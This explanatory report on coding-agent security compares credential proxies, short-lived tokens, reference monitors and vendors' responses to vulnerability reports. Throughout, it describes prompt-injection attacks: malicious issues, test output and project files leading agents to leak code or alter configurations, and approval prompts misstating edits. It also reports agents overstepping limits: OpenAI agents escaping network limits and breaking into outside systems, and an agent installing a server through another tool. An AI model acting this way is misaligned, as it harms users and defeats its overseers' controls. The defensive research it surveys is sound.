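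Developers also publish keys by accident. Ganesan cites a 2026 survey of public GitHub by the security company GitGuardian, which found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files. About 9 per cent of them (2,117) were valid. The survey did not count victims or cover leaks outside public GitHub. Long-lived keys, which make such accidents worse, are common. In another study that Ganesan cites, 53 per cent of 5,205 open-source MCP servers relied on static keys or personal access tokens, while only 8.5 per cent used OAuth, a standard for giving programs limited access.

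### Misuse without theft

In a 2025 incident, a malicious issue in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish their contents in a public pull request. The attacker did not need a copy of the token the agent was using with GitHub's MCP server. That token covered every repository the user could reach, which Ganesan identifies as the root cause.

The same distinction applies to SSH agents, an older kind of tool unrelated to AI. An SSH agent is a program that holds a user's SSH keys and signs login requests with them. By default, Docker Sandboxes lets programs in the sandbox use the host's SSH agent. Those programs can request signatures but cannot copy the keys. While connected to the SSH agent, they can log in to any server that accepts one of the keys and that the sandbox's network rules let them reach.

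### Keeping the real credential outside

Cowork keeps the user's credentials in the host's keychain and instead gives its virtual machine a session token with reduced permissions. Anthropic says this token can be revoked separately from the user's credentials, so stopping a compromised session doesn't have to log the user out everywhere. Cowork's proxy has checked for this token since the Files API case.

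Claude Code's cloud sessions go further and put a proxy between the agent and GitHub. Anthropic describes the arrangement in its security documentation, and Anthropic gives the detailed rules in its guide to cloud environments:

1. The user connects a GitHub account, and Anthropic stores the GitHub credential, encrypted, on its own servers.
2. The session's virtual machine receives a short-lived credential that is valid only for that session.
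3. When the agent pushes a change, Git presents this credential to the proxy.
4. The proxy verifies the credential and checks the request. It rejects branch deletions, and it serves GitHub API requests only for repositories attached to the session.
5. The proxy replaces the session credential with the real one and forwards the request to GitHub.

If a proxy keeps the GitHub token off the agent's machine, an injected instruction cannot make the agent send the token out. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a similar proxy for cloud keys would have left Claude with no keys to send.

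When Anthropic introduced the proxy, it checked that the agent pushed only to the branch set for the session. But according to the current documentation, the proxy does not limit which branches a push can update, and any limits depend on the rules the user sets on GitHub.

Cloud sessions can use other services in a similar way through "network secrets". The user stores a key and lists the hosts that should receive it, and a proxy adds the key after a request leaves the virtual machine. This hides the key but may also open a new route for data to leave, because storing a secret usually lets sessions reach its hosts even if the network settings would otherwise block them. Anthropic warns that an agent with broad access to an allowed service might use that service to send data out.

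### What a proxy has to get right

Most requests to outside services are encrypted, so a proxy that adds a key has to decrypt each request, insert the key and re-encrypt it. The agent's machine must accept the proxy's certificate. Alternatively, an MCP server outside the sandbox can make the authenticated request and return only the result.

Docker Sandboxes gives the agent a placeholder instead of the real key. A proxy substitutes the real key only in requests to approved hosts, so a placeholder sent to an attacker is useless. A service may still repeat the key in its reply, for example in an error message that quotes the request. For keys that users set up themselves, the proxy searches replies for the key in several encodings and masks it, but Docker says this cannot catch every case.

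Docker can also fetch a key by running a helper program on the host. It tells users to keep such programs out of any folder the sandbox can write to, since an agent could otherwise change a program that runs outside the sandbox. The same weakness allowed several of the sandbox escapes at Cursor, OpenAI and Google.

Hiding a key from the model protects it less than keeping it off the agent's machine. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* describes "runtime secrets" for agents on Cursor's servers. Cursor removes the secrets' values from tool results, transcripts and commits, which keeps the agent from accidentally repeating a key in its output. But Cursor still loads the values as environment variables, so programs that the agent runs, such as a test suite or a package's install script, can read them.

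Vyskočil and colleagues conclude that even the key to the model must be hidden from the program that uses it. Their Terok system hides both the model key and the GitHub login, and can encrypt the stored secrets with the host's security chip.

A proxy also cannot hide a key that is already in the project. Anthropic says that when Claude Code uploads a local repository to a cloud session, it leaves out uncommitted changes to files with names typical of credentials if the upload is from macOS or Linux, but not if it is from native Windows. Any committed key is uploaded with the rest of the code.

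Storing keys in one place makes them easier to protect and monitor, but one breach can expose many users' keys, as happened at OpenCode's hosted service. A single developer can avoid that risk by running a proxy on her own computer, but she is then responsible for securing the computer.

### Tokens that expire

A leaked token does less damage if it permits few actions and expires soon. For access to cloud services, Cursor recommends short-lived identity tokens over long-lived keys. The agent's machine obtains a token signed by Cursor and presents it to a provider such as Amazon, which can verify the signature. The user does not have to store a permanent Amazon key in the agent's environment. Claude Code can run a script that fetches a short-lived key from a company's secret store.

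Rubín distinguishes an access token, which works until it expires, from a refresh token, which can sometimes be exchanged for new access tokens. Even if the access token is short-lived, a thief who takes both may keep access long after the first access token expires. Codex renews its ChatGPT login automatically during use, which is convenient for the user but makes the stored login more valuable to a thief.

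Logging out of Copilot's command-line tool removes the token from the computer but does not revoke it, so a stolen copy may still work. GitHub tells users to revoke the tool's access in their account settings. After an infostealer infection, Rubín advises revoking AI sessions and replacing other exposed keys from a clean device.

Token expiry does little to prevent misuse during the session. An agent can copy a repository or push a harmful change within seconds, so even a token that lasts ten minutes gives an attacker enough time.

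### Agent Authenticator

Ganesan proposes giving agents something like a passkey. A passkey is a pair of cryptographic keys for one website. The private key stays on the person's device, and the browser determines which site it is used for, so a fake site cannot collect a usable login. A person has to approve each use, so passkeys themselves are unsuitable for an agent that works alone.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys in secure hardware. It runs outside the agent's account or sandbox and works as follows:

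1. The authenticator creates a key pair for one service and gives that service evidence of how well the hardware protects the key.
2. The user reads a mandate in plain language and signs it with her own passkey. It states which services and actions are allowed, which actions need fresh approval, and when it expires.
3. When the agent wants to act, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection. The model cannot substitute another address.
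4. The authenticator checks the request against the mandate. If the action needs fresh approval, the user receives a description of it, possibly on her phone, and her approval covers that action only.
5. The authenticator signs the request. The service checks the signature, the mandate and any approval, then issues a short-lived token that works only together with the agent's key.

An agent can pass part of its authority to another agent if the mandate permits it. Suppose the first mandate allows services *S* and actions *A* until time *t*. The second mandate, with services *S*′, actions *A*′ and expiry *t*′, must satisfy

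*S*′ ⊆ *S*, *A*′ ⊆ *A*, *t*′ ≤ *t*.

The second agent can therefore never have more authority than the first.

This would protect strongly against theft, because malware running under the user's account could not copy a key out of the hardware, and a stolen token would be useless without that key. The malware could still request a signature from the authenticator. The authenticator is supposed to reject requests from programs it did not start, but Ganesan acknowledges that most desktop operating systems cannot reliably prove which program made a request.

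Ganesan has not yet built a full version of the design, so there are no measurements. He judges that it would have blocked three of five real incidents and contained the other two, one of which involved GitHub's MCP server. Containment depends on what the mandate covers. If it covered both a private and a public repository, injected text could still lead the agent to copy data from the private one to the public one.

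Ganesan's design also relies on people to approve high-risk actions such as publishing a package. Anthropic's testers handled permission prompts poorly, which is a reason for caution. Ganesan's prompts should be rarer and easier to understand than the ones those testers saw, but nobody has tested whether people would read them carefully.

### Whose name is on the action

When an agent uses the developer's token, a service often cannot distinguish the agent's actions from the developer's. Anthropic considers it an open question whether an agent should have its own identity or inherit the user's, and suggests the answer may be a mix of the two. Ganesan's design mixes them by giving the agent its own key, which the service links to a person's account and can revoke separately.

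Claude Code's auto-fix feature replies to pull request comments under the user's GitHub name, with a label saying that Claude Code wrote the reply. The label helps human readers, but it may make no difference to automated workflows that react to comments. Anthropic suggests turning the feature off where a comment can deploy infrastructure. There, an agent could trigger a deployment just by replying to a reviewer, without anyone stealing the credential.

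Cursor's cloud agents sign every commit with a hardware-protected key, and GitHub marks these commits "Verified". The mark shows that a commit came from Cursor, but not whether the user or a stranger's bug report prompted it. A harmful commit from a manipulated agent would have the same mark and could satisfy a project's rule requiring signed commits.

### One job, three arrangements

Suppose the bug report in the running example contains hidden instructions, the agent follows them, and the attacker can receive data from the agent. The table compares three ways of giving the agent GitHub access in this situation. The one-hour lifetime is only an example.

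| Arrangement | What the attacker could steal | What the attacker could do through the agent | What the attacker could keep doing afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A long-lived token for all the developer's repositories, in an environment variable | The token and the code in every repository | Read and change every repository | The same, from any computer, until the token expires or she revokes it |
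| The same token, added by a proxy outside the sandbox | The code in every repository, but not the token | Read and change every repository | Nothing with the token |
| A one-hour token for one repository, in an environment variable | The token and the code in that repository | Read and change that repository | The same, from any computer, until the hour is over |

The proxy in the second row prevents theft of the token but does not reduce what the agent can do with it. The narrow token in the third row can be stolen, but it gives a thief little access. For most developers with many repositories, the narrow token would probably limit the damage more, since the proxy alone still exposes all of their code. It works best to combine them by having the proxy hold a token for one repository. Claude Code's cloud sessions come close to this by limiting GitHub API requests to the attached repositories.

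None of these arrangements undoes what the agent has already done. A harmful change stays in the repository after the token expires. If the attacker's text led the agent to save instructions in the project's notes, the agent may follow them in its next session, and the proxy will add the real credential to that session's requests too.

Hiding the key also does not solve the confused deputy problem. The user in Hardy's example destroyed the billing records without obtaining the compiler's permission to write to them. Similarly, a bug report could lead the agent to replace the project's signing key with the attacker's. All three arrangements would let the agent push this change, as would a proxy with a narrow token, because the change is to the one repository the agent is supposed to edit.

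A GitHub rule can require another person to review a change before it enters the main branch. This limits what the agent can do with its access, however well the credential is hidden. But Anthropic notes that such a rule does not stop an agent in a cloud session if the user has permission to bypass it. A developer who administers her own project may have that permission.

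## Can security be made independent of the model?

An agent that cannot see its GitHub token can still use it to push a harmful change. Something has to check the push itself, and the check is weak if it relies on the same model that a stranger's text has misled. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* therefore proposes treating the model as untrusted and enforcing security rules outside it. The rules are meant to block forbidden actions whether they result from an attack, a mistake or a misaligned goal in the model.

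Software can enforce rules without relying on the model. Choosing the rules is harder, because a request such as "fix the failing test" does not state them. Several of the systems described below use a language model to supply them.

### The reference monitor

A reference monitor checks every action an untrusted program requests against a policy, then allows or refuses it. The idea comes from James Anderson's 1972 study for the US Air Force. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies Anderson's three conditions to agents: nothing can bypass the monitor, nothing it controls can alter it, and people can verify that it works. A line in the system prompt that forbids touching the signing keys meets none of these conditions, because only the model enforces it.

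Li and colleagues also compared agent tools with 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. They judged that only 11 of the mechanisms had an equivalent in agent tools with similar protection, and that 65 had none. The counts depend on their classification, which they revised for 2 of the 25 mechanisms they tested. But the general pattern is plausible, since agents gained the functions of an operating system in about three years.

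Complete mediation requires that every request be checked. This is difficult for an agent tool because an agent can produce the same effect in many ways. It can change a file with the editing tool, a shell command, or a program that the command starts. Li and colleagues found that three command-line agents had checks that covered one tool but not every other route to the same effect. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* allows a monitor to consist of several parts, such as a network proxy and a gateway for tool calls, as long as together they catch every relevant action before it happens. The monitor must also withstand attacks by the model, much as an operating system must handle any request from a hostile program.

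One way to cover more routes is to check the system calls that commands make. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a monitor that does this for coding agents. In one test, a malicious tool did its advertised job and also deleted a system file. The tool call looked harmless, so defences that inspected only tool calls either missed the attack or blocked much ordinary work. AgentBouncer blocked the deletion and let the agent finish its task.

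AgentBouncer cut the number of successful attacks from 338 to 36 out of 340, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. However, a language model decides the cases that its fixed rules do not cover, so the check still depends on a model's judgement even though it is outside the agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects to such monitors because nobody can prove what they will allow, and an attacker may be able to mislead the second model too.

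### Eleven attacks and five principles

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* examines eleven published attacks on agents and identifies the established security principles that each one violated.

| Principle | What it requires | Attacks that violated it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | Sensitive data does not reach places that should not have it | 11 |
| Least privilege | The agent has only the access its task needs | 6 |
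| Complete mediation | The monitor checks every request | 3 |
| Tamper resistance | The agent cannot alter the components that enforce the rules | 2 |
| Allowing for human error | The design still works when people misjudge or misconfigure something | 2 |

The counts come from the paper's own table, which differs slightly from its descriptions of three of the attacks.

One attack led Claude Code to send secrets from a developer's machine to an outsider. Anthropic had mistakenly allowed a command to run without human approval even though it could send data out. This violated least privilege, because the agent could use the command with any arguments, even when the task didn't call for it. It also violated secure information flow, because nothing in the system linked the secrets the agent had read to the request it then sent.

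The attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, exploited a failure of tamper resistance. Amp could edit its own configuration file, which included the list of commands it could run automatically. An injected instruction could therefore cause Amp to add a command to the list and then run it without approval. The paper recommends putting such files beyond the agent's reach and requiring a person to approve changes to them.

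The analysis is useful for grouping the attacks, but it is weak evidence that the principles would have prevented them, because the paper applies them retrospectively to cases it selected itself. Every attack violates secure information flow, so that label does little to identify the missing defence. For several cases, the paper also acknowledges that its remedy needs a task-specific policy, which nobody can yet produce reliably.

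### A harness that stores the permissions

Bouras and colleagues built a monitor for coding agents called CapScope. It grants capabilities, each of which is permission for one kind of effect within a stated scope, such as writing files in the source folder. The harness sets and checks them as follows:

1. Before the agent reads any project file, a separate model call receives the user's request and the names of the project's files, but not their contents. It predicts what the task will need to read, write and run.
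2. Ordinary code in the harness checks this prediction, turns it into the maximum permissions for the whole task, and freezes them.
3. When the main agent delegates work to a sub-agent, it proposes permissions for it. The harness discards any that exceed the maximum.
4. The harness checks each tool call against the permissions of the particular agent that made it.

The permissions are in the harness, outside the context, where the model can neither read nor change them. A capability is a pair (*e*, φ), where *e* is an effect (read, write or exec) and φ is a test on the arguments. If agent *i* has the set of capabilities Σ*ᵢ*, a proposed call (*t*, **a**) goes ahead only if

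there is some (*e*, φ) in Σ*ᵢ* with eff(*t*) = *e* and φ(**a**) true,

where eff(*t*) is the effect of the tool *t*. For a file, φ tests whether the path lies in a permitted folder. For a command, it tests the program and its arguments, and treats each part of a compound command separately. The check never asks where the idea for the call came from, so it does not need to recognise an injection.

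In the running example, suppose the main agent assigns one sub-agent, called the runner, to run the tests and another, called the patcher, to make the repair. The runner is allowed to read the test folder and run pytest. As before, the test output includes a false notice that the signing key has changed.

| | Allowed call | Refused call |
|---|---|---|
| What the runner requests | Run pytest on the login tests | Write the new key into a source file |
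| Effect | Exec | Write |
| Matching capability | Permission to run pytest | None |
| Result | The tests run, and the false notice enters the runner's context | The harness blocks the write and informs the model |

A single policy for the whole job could not block the second call, because the patcher needs permission to edit source files and the runner would share it. CapScope's protection comes from separating the runner's permissions from the patcher's. That protection would be weaker if the runner passed the notice back and the main agent included it in the patcher's instructions, since the patcher could then make the edit with its own permission.

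### What CapScope achieved

Bouras and colleagues tested four arrangements on five small Python repairs. They put the injected text in five places, including a README, a source comment and the test output, and ran each combination three times.

| Arrangement | Attacks that took effect | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 s |
| One fixed policy for every task | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 s |
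| One policy written for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 s |

The fixed policy made almost no difference because it blocked familiar dangers such as reading SSH keys, while the attacks used ordinary actions within the project. Most of the gain came from giving each agent its own permissions. The model still proposed the injected action in 34 of the 75 CapScope runs, but the harness let it through in only three. All three attacks came through AGENTS.md, the project's instruction file. Bouras and colleagues attribute such failures to permissions that were too broad and to injected text that influenced how the main agent described a subtask.

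CapScope completed fewer repairs, but the difference was small enough that it could be due to chance. Of its seven failures, two happened because the initial prediction left out permission to edit the source. In two others, the runner proposed the right edit but it never reached the patcher. The other three runs fixed the bug but reached the time limit. The delay was more noticeable. The median time was 208 seconds, partly because a model kept retrying refused calls.

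The tests used short tasks and one inexpensive model, Qwen3.5-flash, so the results may not carry over to a large project. CapScope checks only the tool calls that the agent requests. When pytest runs the harmful test file in the example, the file's code could change the signing key without a tool call that the harness could refuse. CapScope therefore needs a sandbox around it, as Bouras and colleagues say. It is also not designed to keep data confidential.

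### Tracking where information came from

Information flow control addresses confidentiality by labeling data and carrying the labels along as a program uses it. *SPA* (2026) distinguishes between confidentiality labels, which keep sensitive data from parties without permission to receive it, and integrity labels, which keep untrustworthy data from influencing actions that require trustworthy data.

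Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026), in *Flowsh*, apply this to an agent's shell. In their system, a label states whether data is trusted and who may read it. When an agent combines data from two sources, the result is untrusted if either source was, and only people permitted to read both may read it. Suppose the developer's agent reads a public bug report and then some private source code that she shares with one colleague. The combined label is

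(untrusted, everyone ∩ {developer, colleague}) = (untrusted, {developer, colleague}).

Flowsh permits a network request if everything that influenced it is trusted, or if the recipient is allowed to read all of that data. Before opening the private code, the agent could post a comment on the public bug report. Afterwards, the same comment would fail both tests, so Flowsh would block it unless the developer approved it.

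Nobody can reliably predict what a shell command will do, so Flowsh monitors which files the command opens and which addresses it contacts. Flowsh checks each network request before sending it. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them or asks the user. It also stores labels with the files, which helps with injections that outlast a session. For example, a note that the agent saves based on a stranger's bug report is still labeled "untrusted" in later sessions.

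Kim and colleagues tested Flowsh under the severe assumption that an attacker controlled everything the model produced once injected text reached it. They compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox on 17 office and research tasks and on the 89 command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench.

| | Permissive sandbox | Flowsh |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that succeeded with no approvals available | 51 of 51 | 0 of 40 |
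| Office and research tasks completed, with approvals | 96.1% | 88.2% |
| Approval requests per completed task | 6.7 | 1.2 |
| The same tasks completed, without approvals | 94.1% | 58.8% |
| Terminal-Bench tasks completed, with approvals | 77.5% | 67.8% |
| Approval requests per completed task | 9.7 | 0.4 |
| The same tasks completed, without approvals | 77.9% | 61.8% |

The zero-in-40 result is strong evidence that enforcement can work without the model's help, at least against attacks the policy covers. The figures with approvals are more optimistic because the simulated approver refused every attack. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer than one in seven dangerous commands, though they answered many more prompts than Flowsh would produce.

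Flowsh's tested policy also has a gap. It lets a command influenced by untrusted text write inside the task's own folder, since an agent could hardly work otherwise. In the running example, the attacker's signing key would go into an ordinary source file in that folder, so Flowsh would probably allow the edit unless the developer had marked the file as protected. CapScope would refuse the edit when the runner requested it, but would not detect private code leaving through a permitted command, so it could be useful to combine the two designs.

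### When the model mixes its sources

Labels work best when a system can tell which data influenced an action. A language model processes its whole context together, so at present the only safe assumption is that every source influenced every output. Once the agent has read enough sources, everything it produces has the most restrictive label, a problem known as label explosion. This can stop the agent from completing tasks. In Kim and colleagues' results without approvals, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that involved both untrusted and confidential data, as much of a coding agent's work does.

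Designers can keep some untrusted text away from the main model. In the dual-LLM pattern, which *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) credits to Simon Willison, one model has tools but never receives untrusted data, and a second model reads that data but has no tools. This suits tasks like extracting a date from an email, but is less suitable when the agent has to learn how to do the job from untrusted documentation.

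*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests measuring influence instead, for example by removing one source and checking whether the model still proposes the same action. That could reduce false alarms considerably, but estimating influence would reintroduce uncertainty into a system that is attractive mainly because it avoids it.

### Controls an organisation can hand out

CapScope and Flowsh are research prototypes. In *Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering*, Gore (2026) asked the more practical question of whether an organisation could give its developers existing security controls as part of the harness. Gore built SHarD, a version of the open-source Pi harness that installs with a sandbox, a scanner for harmful skills and a ban on certain deletion commands.

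Gore ran 23 tests in four phases: on Claude Code and Codex with their permissive settings, on the same tools with added controls, on plain Pi, and on SHarD. A pass scored 1, a partial failure 0.5 and a failure 0.

| | Without controls | With controls | With controls, leaving out the content tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 60.9% | 87.0% | 100% |
| Codex | 45.7% | 69.6% | 75% |
| Pi, then SHarD | 52.3% | 78.3% | 100% |

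The content tests covered a fourth control, a filter for malicious text, which Gore left out of SHarD. The filter reacted in only one of the nine tests meant for it, and it broke the skill scanner after mistaking it for an attack. The controls that worked had rules that Gore could write as code and enforce close to where the agent acts.

SHarD scored 100 per cent by passing 14 simple tests, which Gore designed only to find out whether each control worked at all. The score does not show that SHarD would resist a determined attacker. The tests do show that the controls still worked after being packaged and installed automatically, which is useful to an organisation whose developers will not configure a sandbox themselves.

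In one test, Gore asked plain Pi to install a malicious MCP server. Pi does not support MCP, so the agent searched the computer, found Claude Code and installed the server there. A sandbox that confined the agent to its own folders could have prevented this. In another test, SHarD's agent happened to notice the skill scanner, became suspicious and rejected an injection before reading it. It did not do this again in similar tests.

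### Turning a request into a policy

A monitor is only as good as its policy, and users rarely state one. No monitor could have enforced the unstated restrictions in Yang and colleagues' study of automated checkers.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes automatically translating requests into formal policies and then verifying the translation. Because ordinary language is ambiguous, no procedure can check with certainty that the policy matches the request for every action in every situation. The translator also has to know what words such as "sensitive" mean in a particular project.

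Researchers have made some progress in translating written requirements into policies. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to write policies and another to criticise them, with formal checks on the result. On a medical benchmark, these policies covered substantially more of the written requirements than earlier hand-coded rules, though greater coverage does not prove that each rule means what its author intended. *Environment Steering* (2026) also generates policies with a model. It warns that they may be too strict or too permissive, and the researchers checked theirs by hand.

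This dependence on a model is less dangerous if the model writes the policy before reading any untrusted text. CapScope's initial prediction can be wrong, but a bug report cannot influence it. The worst likely result is that the model mistakenly writes a policy that is too broad or too narrow.

### Policies that change during the work

Freezing the policy at the start causes problems too, because an agent often discovers what it needs only after it has begun. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a monitor called PORTICO that starts the agent with a small set of permissions. A written contract lists the other permissions the agent may request and the event that ends each one. The agent's requests cannot add permissions to the contract. In the running example, access to the package registry could begin with the upgrade and end when the tests pass on the new version.

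PORTICO rejected all ten attempts to use a permission after it had ended, while an otherwise identical system without expiry allowed all ten. The two designs make this result expected, so it mainly confirms that the mechanism works. Somebody still has to write the contract, and it won't cover needs they didn't anticipate. *DelegateGuard* (2026) adds a sensible rule for delegated work. When the monitor withdraws an agent's permission, it also withdraws any permissions derived from that one.

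According to *Kairos* (2026), a monitor that can only allow or block an action must decide at once, often without knowing enough about the user's intention, so it errs towards either blocking legitimate actions or allowing attacks. *Kairos* proposes holding an action until the monitor can judge it better. Flowsh does this for files, but nobody can recall a network request once it has reached its destination.

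Other exceptions need a person's approval. A developer may want the tool to publish part of a private file or follow instructions from an outside manual, and a strict policy would forbid both. Each exception she grants makes the tool more useful but relies on her judgement.

### How much better models would help

The strongest argument for relying on models is that they have become much harder to fool. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, every model tested resisted all 105 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, even without policy enforcement. A more resistant model would also make external controls less of a burden, because it would propose fewer forbidden actions, lose less time to refusals and send fewer requests to the user. Interpreting a vague instruction also requires a person or a model.

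But even if the 105 attacks were a fair random sample, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of nearly 3 per cent. The attacks were also a fixed set, and real attackers can adapt. Anthropic, which has an interest in the quality of its models, says that protection in the model "will never be 100% effective" and cannot stand alone. It distinguishes the likelihood of a failure, which better models have reduced, from the possible damage, which has grown as users give agents more access.

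Improving external rules is also more predictable than improving a model. If an engineer removes an action from the permitted set and the monitor works correctly, every previously forbidden action stays forbidden. Retraining offers no such assurance, since the model may become better at resisting one kind of attack and worse at resisting another. People can also inspect a written policy before anyone has thought of a particular attack.

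More capable models may also defeat external controls by finding weaknesses in the software that confines them. At OpenAI, agents in separate sandboxes used a shared package service to communicate and to bypass limits on their network access. They broke into systems at Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster, with no outside attacker directing them. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this to incomplete mediation. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the package service could still make requests for them. This explanation is convincing, but it also shows that the approach is demanding, because an organisation has to examine every service its agents can reach, including those it built for other purposes that had caused no trouble before.

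## Which failures count as the vendor's vulnerability?

Vendors have rejected several reports of flaws in agent tools, saying the tool worked as designed. When a vendor accepts a report as a vulnerability, it normally fixes the flaw, tells customers which version has the fix and often requests a CVE number. If it rejects the report, the behaviour may stay as it is or change without notice, and the researcher usually does not receive a bug bounty, the reward many vendors pay outsiders for reporting flaws.

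### The argument from consent

The vendors' argument has three premises:

1. The user chose to trust the project, or whatever else the agent read.
2. The user approved the action, or chose a mode in which the agent need not ask.
3. The tool did only what its permissions allowed.

If all three are true, the attacker crossed no boundary that the vendor had promised to maintain, and the outcome follows from the user's own decisions. A refusal may rest on only one or two of the premises. GitHub states the second in its bounty rules for Copilot: "Copilot proposes; you decide." Anthropic tells Claude Code users that they are responsible for checking proposed code and commands before approving them. In its list of findings that it closes without action, OpenClaw applies similar reasoning to people who share a gateway.

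The argument has respectable precedents. Nobody considers it a flaw in pytest, for instance, that it runs whatever code a project's tests contain.

### Did the user trust the project?

Anthropic considers it a vulnerability in Claude Code if a project's settings take effect before the user answers the trust prompt, but treats this as intended behavior once the user has answered. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic fixed CVE-2026-33068, which let a project skip the prompt.

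The security company Adversa AI reported in *TrustFall* (2026) that in four command-line agents, including Claude Code, accepting the trust prompt could also start programs that the project had specified. Anthropic declined the report because accepting the prompt means consenting to the project's whole configuration.

Adversa AI objects that users could not tell what they were agreeing to, though it does not dispute Anthropic's right to put the boundary there. An earlier Claude Code prompt warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code and offered to open the project with its MCP servers disabled. In the version Adversa AI tested, the prompt asked only whether the user had created or trusted the project, and mentioned that Claude Code could read, edit and execute files "here". A developer could easily take "here" to mean the project folder rather than her whole account. A more informative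 prompt was possible, since Gemini CLI's listed the project's MCP servers by name.

Anthropic had once responded differently to a similar complaint. It fixed the hooks flaw by making the warning in the trust prompt clearer. If Check Point is right that the hook ran only after the user had accepted the prompt, Anthropic was treating an uninformative prompt as a vulnerability.

Anthropic and Microsoft used the same premise to decline Forever Security's EMBRACE reports about browsers built into coding tools. Weizman, who wrote up that research, told Zorz that a tool is unusable in a project the user has not trusted, so everyone accepts, and the prompt "provides zero protection to the user". That goes too far, since someone who receives an archive from a stranger can still refuse, and refusing gives some protection now that Anthropic has fixed settings that took effect too early. But Weizman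 is right that the choice is a poor one, because a developer who wants the agent's help in judging an unfamiliar project has to trust the project first.

The threat model does not seem to settle every case for Anthropic either. According to Zorz, Anthropic declined a report that Forever filed on 23 July and accepted one that another company, Noma Security, filed the next day. If both reports described the same behaviour, the outcome depended on how the companies presented it or on who read the reports.

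Microsoft had already taken this position in 2025. According to Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, Microsoft declined a report about instructions hidden in a project because the behaviour matched the intended design of workspace trust. Workspace trust is Microsoft's name for the decision a user makes at the trust prompt. Nineteen days later, after Tenable had reproduced the problem again and shared a draft of its publication, Microsoft said it was passing the material to its engineers.

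The first premise is weakest for unattended runs. Claude Code never shows the trust prompt in these runs, as Adversa AI points out, so the user's answer cannot justify what happens in them. At most, a maintainer consented when setting up the pipeline, before the pull requests it would process existed. Google did treat Gemini CLI's automatic trust of folders in unattended runs as a vulnerability.

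### Did the user approve the action?

*GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, reported that approval prompts in AI coding tools could misstate what the agent was about to change. Wiz had told six vendors about the problem in February and March.

| Vendor and product | Date of report | Response by 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Q Developer) | 5 March | Fixed on 27 May; CVE-2026-12958 |
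| Google (Antigravity) | 26 February | Fixed on 22 May; still considering a CVE number |
| Cursor | 27 February | Fixed on 5 June; CVE-2026-50549 |
| Augment | 12 and 14 February | Acknowledged on 24 February; no fix |
| Cognition (Windsurf) | 2 March | Acknowledged on 23 June; no fix |
| Anthropic (Claude Code) | 14 February | Rejected on 15 February as outside its threat model |

Three of the six vendors treated the problem as a vulnerability and fixed it, which is half rather than the majority Wiz describes. Their fixes took 83 to 98 days. Wiz praises Google's response and criticises a competitor's, but Google owns Wiz, as SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* notes. Amazon and Cursor, which have no such tie, also treated the problem as a vulnerability. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* found no evidence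 that attackers had used the flaw.

The second premise was false for Amazon's product, because the agent changed the file first and then offered to undo the change. Anthropic had a much better case, because the user had consented twice, first by trusting the folder and then by explicitly approving the edit. Anthropic held that a malicious project in those circumstances fell outside its threat model.

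Wiz answers that informed consent requires accurate information. In its test of Claude Code, the model's reasoning had identified the file's real target, but the prompt showed the user only a harmless name, so reading the prompt more carefully would not have helped.

Wiz has the stronger argument, and Anthropic's current documentation supports it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before its file tools read or write outside the project folder, and Anthropic says of this limit that "the boundary is a permission prompt". A prompt that names the wrong file is therefore a defect in the boundary itself. If the prompt is accurate and the user carelessly approves it, the vendor can fairly say that the tool worked correctly.

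Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that an internal review had led it to ship a warning about such edits in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before the report. Wiz lists the later version 2.1.42 as the one concerned, and confirms the warning only in versions from 2.1.173. The early warning may have missed the case that Wiz tested, or one of the accounts may be wrong about the version. Either way, Anthropic had judged the behaviour worth changing and still closed the report as outside its threat model, so a vendor that rejects a report does not necessarily think the behaviour is fine.

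The second premise has also become harder to use since auto mode became the default. In the May 2026 version of its bounty policy, Anthropic considers a case where a user lets Claude Code edit project files without asking, and another program then runs one of those files. It holds the user "that enables auto-accept-edits mode" responsible. That was fair for an optional mode, but auto mode also allows most project edits, and the user may never have chosen it. According to Anthropic's documentation, auto mode's classifier reviews riskier actions "instead of you". If the classifier wrongly approves an action, the vendor's software made the decision, and it would be odd to call that the user's consent.

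### Did the tool stay within its permissions?

In October 2026 GitHub declined a report from Adversa AI that a web page could lead Copilot's command-line tool, running unattended, to send out a developer's secrets. According to Heaton (2026), in *Your AI coding agent can read everything you can*, GitHub's position was that the user had chosen to point the agent at untrusted content. Heaton, a technology adviser, concludes that the supplier is making the customer responsible for both what the agent reads and what it can reach.

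The refusal is consistent with GitHub's published rules, which exclude reports that only show outside text influencing Copilot. GitHub accepts prompt injection reports if the attack also gets past a control that GitHub enforces. The unattended mode requires no confirmation, so the attack did not bypass a confirmation step. The table gives the rule for three products.

| Product | Not eligible | Eligible |
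|---|---|---|
| Copilot's proposed changes | Outside text influenced a change that the user then approved | Copilot applied or ran the change without the confirmation it normally requires |
| Coding agent on GitHub's servers | An issue influenced the agent's work inside the repository assigned to it | The agent reached another repository, secret or network resource, or its changes skipped a required review |
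| GitHub's MCP server | Repository content led a model to call a tool | The server returned data, or took an action, that the user's token does not permit |

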